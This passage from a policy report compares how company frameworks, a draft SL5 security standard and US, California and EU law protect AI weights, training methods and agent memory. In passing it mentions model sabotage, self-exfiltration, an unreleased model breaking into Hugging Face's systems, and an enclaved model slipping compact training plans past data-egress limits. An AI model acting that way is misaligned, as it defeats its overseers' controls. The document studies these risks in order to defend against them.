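On present evidence, weights are still more valuable to steal than the experience agents have stored. A store of notes can't do anything without a capable model to read it, and it usually adds less capability than moving to the next generation of models. The exceptions are notes on procedures that no public source describes and that a better base model wouldn't know, such as how to run a particular factory or laboratory process. If agents gather years of such experience and their developer pools it, weights could stop being the more valuable target.

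### Who holds the stores

A developer can keep its weights in a few data centres, but memory tends to build up wherever agents work. If a chatbot remembers its users, the developer usually keeps the notes on its own servers. A company that runs coding agents often stores their skills with its code, both in shared repositories and on employees' laptops. Many businesses rent databases from a cloud provider, which then holds the stored memory and its backups. Goyal and Ray point out that some products, including Claude, also let users export memory and import it elsewhere.

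The number of holders matters, as it did for employees with access to weights. Suppose 1,000 customers each keep a store, and each has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a year without a leak. About ten stores would then leak in a typical year. How bad that is depends on how the developer pools the lessons:

- **Each customer keeps its own.** A leak exposes one customer's notes. The thief gains little general capability, but the developer can't combine what its agents learn.
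- **The developer keeps one central store.** Agents send in lessons and get back only the few notes that fit each task. The store is valuable, but it sits behind an interface, much as weights do.
- **The developer sends the combined store to every customer.** Any one of the ten leaks exposes everything.

The central store is the easiest to defend, but customers could still copy it slowly. If an agent receives three notes per task, a customer would need at least 3,334 tasks to see all 10,000 notes. That is far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the distillation campaigns against Claude, so the developer would have to watch for customers whose requests cover an unusually wide range of subjects. Customers would also have to agree to share what their agents learn. A bank may not want lessons from its own systems to help its competitors, even with the names removed.

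Learning that changes the main model's weights is harder to secure if it happens on customers' premises. With adapters, 1,000 customers would need 1,000 files of perhaps 100 megabytes each, and the developer could keep the main weights in its own data centres. But if every customer's copy of the main model kept learning on site, there would be 1,000 complete weights files in 1,000 buildings. Each would contain nearly all the capability of the original as well as whatever it had learned since, so a thief would need to steal only the least protected copy.

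## What security standards, company commitments and laws protect

Most of the rules that AI developers must follow, or have promised to follow, concern the theft of weights, and few mention training methods, practice tasks or agents' notes. Companies wrote the first rules themselves, in published policies for managing catastrophic risks, and legislators then borrowed from them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of one such policy, calls these policies a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. How a company words its own policy can therefore affect what the law later requires it to protect.

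### Anthropic's policy

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations contain the strictest security language. If a model could help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to argue convincingly that such people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". If a model could replace the world's few leading weapons specialists, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

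Thiergart and colleagues would ask for SL5, the level above, once a company was close to automating AI research.

Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy to pause development if the required protections weren't ready. In the current version, it promises a delay only in certain cases, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

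Anthropic's firmer promise is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it introduced in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes their security aim as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". That month Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 has to stop, excluding sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have a model without working safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than by stealing it. For models that could do junior AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the model itself. That is reasonable for a model at that level, but a rival would have a strong reason to steal one that could speed up its whole research programme.

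Anthropic mentions protecting its methods mostly in less binding documents. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to restrict staff access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings for a training run) and to monitor access to "high value IP". In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." This could mean preventing theft of training methods, tampering with training, or both.

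The roadmap also includes a plan to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour. These records should help catch an insider who copies methods. But they would also put much know-how in one place, so they would need at least as much protection as the methods themselves.

In October 2024 Anthropic removed from its policy a commitment to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. It did so because those models hadn't reached harmful capability levels. The current version has no equivalent commitment, although Anthropic has since accused several Chinese companies of distillation.

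### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat. For High models, OpenAI requires layered defences, continuous monitoring and tight limits on access to protect "against external and internal adversaries".

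An external adversary could be anyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not discussing which attackers it plans to withstand. OpenAI is also unclear about which assets it means to protect. It gives staff access to "systems and data" only when their jobs require it. "Systems and data" could cover methods, training tasks and agent memory, but OpenAI lists none of these, and the attacks it plans for concern access to models or misuse of them.

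OpenAI tests more than it explicitly promises to secure. It measures dangerous capabilities using the best available scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent), and it can test a whole agent system. If a memory store made an agent dangerous, these tests might well reveal it. But OpenAI's security requirements apply to "High capability models", and it doesn't say whether a memory store would count as part of the model.

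OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it thought its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker would gain a great deal by stealing such a model, so OpenAI's choice of which attackers to defend against matters more for Astra than for any of its earlier models.

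Google DeepMind links its security measures to RAND's scale for weights, as Anthropic does. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends security at about SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it lists, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These measures are meant to stop people from stealing the weights.

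Outside reviewers have had a similar focus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. For containment, the reviewers looked for "information security controls to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration" (a model copying itself out). A company could meet that description without mentioning its training methods.

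### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. Even so, it has the broadest list of assets of any of these documents. Thiergart and colleagues count the following as critical:

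- models above a capability threshold that the company chooses
- "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities"
- inputs, which an attacker could use to poison a model or plant a hidden trigger in it
- outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation

The weights get much stronger protection than the rest. All the work takes place on a network with no outside connections, in shielded rooms that people with the highest clearance enter in pairs. Within that network, the weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, its racks block radio emissions, and hardware limits how much data can leave.

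Researchers can't work under those rules, because they need to write and test code quickly. The draft therefore puts most experiments in the outer part of the network. An intruder who got that far could read about new training methods without reaching any weights, but would still have to get the information out of a network with no external connections. That would be far harder than stealing the same information from an ordinary company laptop.

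Even inside an enclave, the limit on outgoing data does little to protect methods. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a powerful model in the enclave could keep traffic low by sending out "high-level experiment plans" for weaker models to carry out. Such a plan might be a few kilobytes long and contain an entirely new training method. The draft calls for other controls for models too small for the limit to protect.

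The draft also sorts staff into five clearance levels according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, with the weights' custodians at the top. A researcher who knew the company's best method but never handled weights might need only a lower clearance. Companies can choose which parts of the US government's standard for secure rooms to apply, depending on whether they want to protect only weights and encryption keys or also prevent "algorithmic IP theft".

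The draft doesn't mention agent memory. The network's isolation would help protect notes that agents write inside it, but the network offers no public service, so notes that agents write while working for customers would be outside it.

### How secure the companies are now

In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were well below the rest. Companies don't publish their levels, so this was an informal judgement from working with them, and it is now 18 months old.

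Anthropic's more recent statements don't specify a RAND level. In February 2026 the company said it expected to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. "Most attackers" sounds closer to SL3 than to SL4, but this interpretation rests on only two words.

SL5 still looks distant. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments and run some of its work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to start running inference in such environments soon, but it hadn't concentrated on the physical security they would need.

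Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for broad security hardening of its systems is July 2027. If both dates are right, the company would have its most valuable model for several months before it finished the hardening.

These estimates are about weights. Thiergart considered methods "a much harder payload to secure" but didn't estimate how well companies protect them. Thiergart also thought that government-style compartments would reduce the industry's productivity too much, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their scale for methods on compartments. They disagree mainly about the strictest compartments, since simple need-to-know rules hinder researchers little.

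### Laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer prevents insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring its unreleased weights without permission. The law has no matching requirement for methods, training tasks or agent memory.

A developer can add those things to its framework voluntarily, but a company that promised to protect its methods would take on a legal risk that a company with a shorter framework would avoid. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks.

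California's reporting rule is narrower still, because developers have to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. By the time anyone could trace an injury to a stolen model, the thief might have had it for months. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a legislative proposal from June 2026, would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident. That would warn the authorities earlier, but the theft part of the definition still covers only weights.

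The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. An introductory paragraph, or recital, suggests doing this by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The detailed measures are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. These measures mainly protect unreleased model parameters, for example by requiring encryption and limits on access. They therefore offer little support to a regulator who wants to protect methods, though the recital offers some.

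### Export controls and trade secrets

In January 2025 the US government added the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export control list. The rule did not add the methods for training these models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it.

Older export rules can apply to technical know-how as well as physical goods. If a kind of know-how is on the control list, a company may need a licence to send it abroad or to show it to a foreign employee in the United States. The rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These exemptions protect universities and open science, but they also mean that the rules no longer apply to a training method once someone lawfully publishes it.

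Trade-secret law covers more of these assets than any AI law does. Under federal law, a trade secret can be a method, a formula, a piece of code or a collection of data. It must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily discover it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training recipe, a set of hidden tests and a store of agents' notes could all qualify. Stealing a trade secret with the intent to benefit a foreign government is economic espionage, which carries a maximum sentence of 15 years. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that prosecutors can use this law against someone who copies files about AI infrastructure.

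The law leaves large gaps in security. It allows a rival to discover a secret independently or work it out by taking apart a product. Federal courts can't stop engineers from changing jobs merely because of what they know. Lawsuits and prosecutions come after the leak, when the method may already have spread. Above all, the law protects the owner's commercial interest, so an owner is free to publish a dangerous method, sell it or decide not to sue.

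### What each document covers

The table covers protection against someone gaining a capability, so it leaves out rules on misuse by ordinary customers. "Implied" means the general wording could include the asset.

| Document | Weights | Methods | Outputs | Tasks and data | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Yes | Only as details to leave out of public reports | No | No | No |
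| Anthropic, security roadmap | Yes | Implied by "model training" | No | Implied | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Yes | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | Yes, most strictly | Yes | Yes | Mainly against tampering | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 | If unreleased | No | No | No | No |
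| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | In a recital | No | In a recital | No |
| US export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Some closed models | No | No | No | No |
| US trade-secret law | If secret | If secret | Unclear | If secret | If secret |

Some of these gaps are sensible. A legislator can define a weights file, and an inspector can check where it is, who can open it and whether it has moved. Methods are harder to define because they have no clear boundaries. If a law required companies to secure "algorithmic insights" without defining the term, a cautious lawyer might tell researchers to stop giving talks.

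Agent memory, by contrast, is a store of notes in a file like any other, and a developer can list the people and programs with access to it. The rules most likely omit it because the people who wrote them were thinking of a model that stays the same after training.

### How the rules would fare if capability moved

If frontier AI capability came to depend on a compact idea, trade-secret law would still apply to anyone who stole it, and the SL5 draft would require keeping it on an isolated network. Laws written for AI would do almost nothing to protect it. A developer could lose the idea through an unguarded chat channel and still comply with California's rule on weights, though it might break a broader commitment in its own framework.

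Cheap retraining would undermine the laws in another way, because many of them use the amount of training compute to decide which models they cover. Byrnes's guess for a human-level system was ten H100 chips for two weeks. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, that comes to:

3,360 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 5 × 10²¹ operations

California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, about 20,000 times higher. Its main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small group with such a system would be exempt on both compute and revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but regulators can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may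 eventually make sense.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and that framework depends on legal compute thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework does not, so it would still apply if OpenAI made a dangerous model trained with too little compute to reach them. Other groups could also make such a model, and the framework wouldn't apply to them.

Company policies would also loosen as the capability spread. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. Lowering safeguards in that case makes sense when their purpose is to keep the capability secret.

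Protection against tampering would still be useful, though. Thiergart argues that security still matters if a rival catches up, because evenly matched countries would have more reason to sabotage each other's systems. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and such a check would be useful even if the weights were no longer worth stealing.

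Which rules protect learned memory depends on where developers store it. If they train it into the main model, the rules on weights cover it. Coverage is less clear when each customer's copy keeps learning on the customer's own machines. California's rule covers unreleased weights, and a developer could argue that it had released those copies or that the customer was now responsible for them. If the memory stays in a separate store, trade-secret law and the customer's ordinary security rules would apply, but the laws on frontier AI probably would not.

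### Wording that could extend the rules

The SL5 draft refers to research that could help adversaries develop comparable capabilities. That wording works in a voluntary standard, where a company can use its judgement, but it is too broad for a law because almost any good paper on training would fit. A legal definition could instead cover only non-public information that is held by a large developer and would cut an outsider's cost of reaching a specified dangerous capability by a factor of at least ten.

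Methods improve about threefold a year, so most individual improvements would fall well below that line. The earlier hypothetical method that cut the cost from $200 million to $200,000 would be far above it. A cheap post-training recipe that gave a free model a dangerous skill would also be far above it, if the alternative was to train a new model. Developers would have to estimate the saving, and they would sometimes get it wrong, particularly for methods tested only on small models. But they already make similar estimates when they decide which experiments to scale up.

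The duty should fall on the company that holds the secret, which would have to limit access and report any theft it knows about, but researchers shouldn't be liable for having an idea. The export rules offer a model for the exemptions, which would cover published work, research intended for publication and anything an outsider discovers independently. This would avoid the main fault of the born-classified rule for nuclear weapons, which applied even to independent discoveries.

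These exemptions would let a developer publish a dangerous method without breaking the law. Preventing that would mean banning publication in advance, as the government tried to do with *The Progressive*. A milder rule could require a large developer to assess the danger before publishing a method above the tenfold line. This rule would apply to few papers and would not affect universities.

The rules would need less new wording to cover agent memory, because companies could build on tests they already run. They would test an agent for dangerous capabilities with and without its memory store. If the agent crossed the threshold only with the store, the rules would treat the store as part of the model and require the same protection for it. This might cover a pooled library of techniques for breaking into networks, but it would never cover a shop's notes on its returns policy.

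Anyone who holds such a store, including a customer or a cloud provider, would have to protect it. The test would also need repeating as the store grew, because an agent that was harmless at release could cross the threshold months later without any change to its weights.
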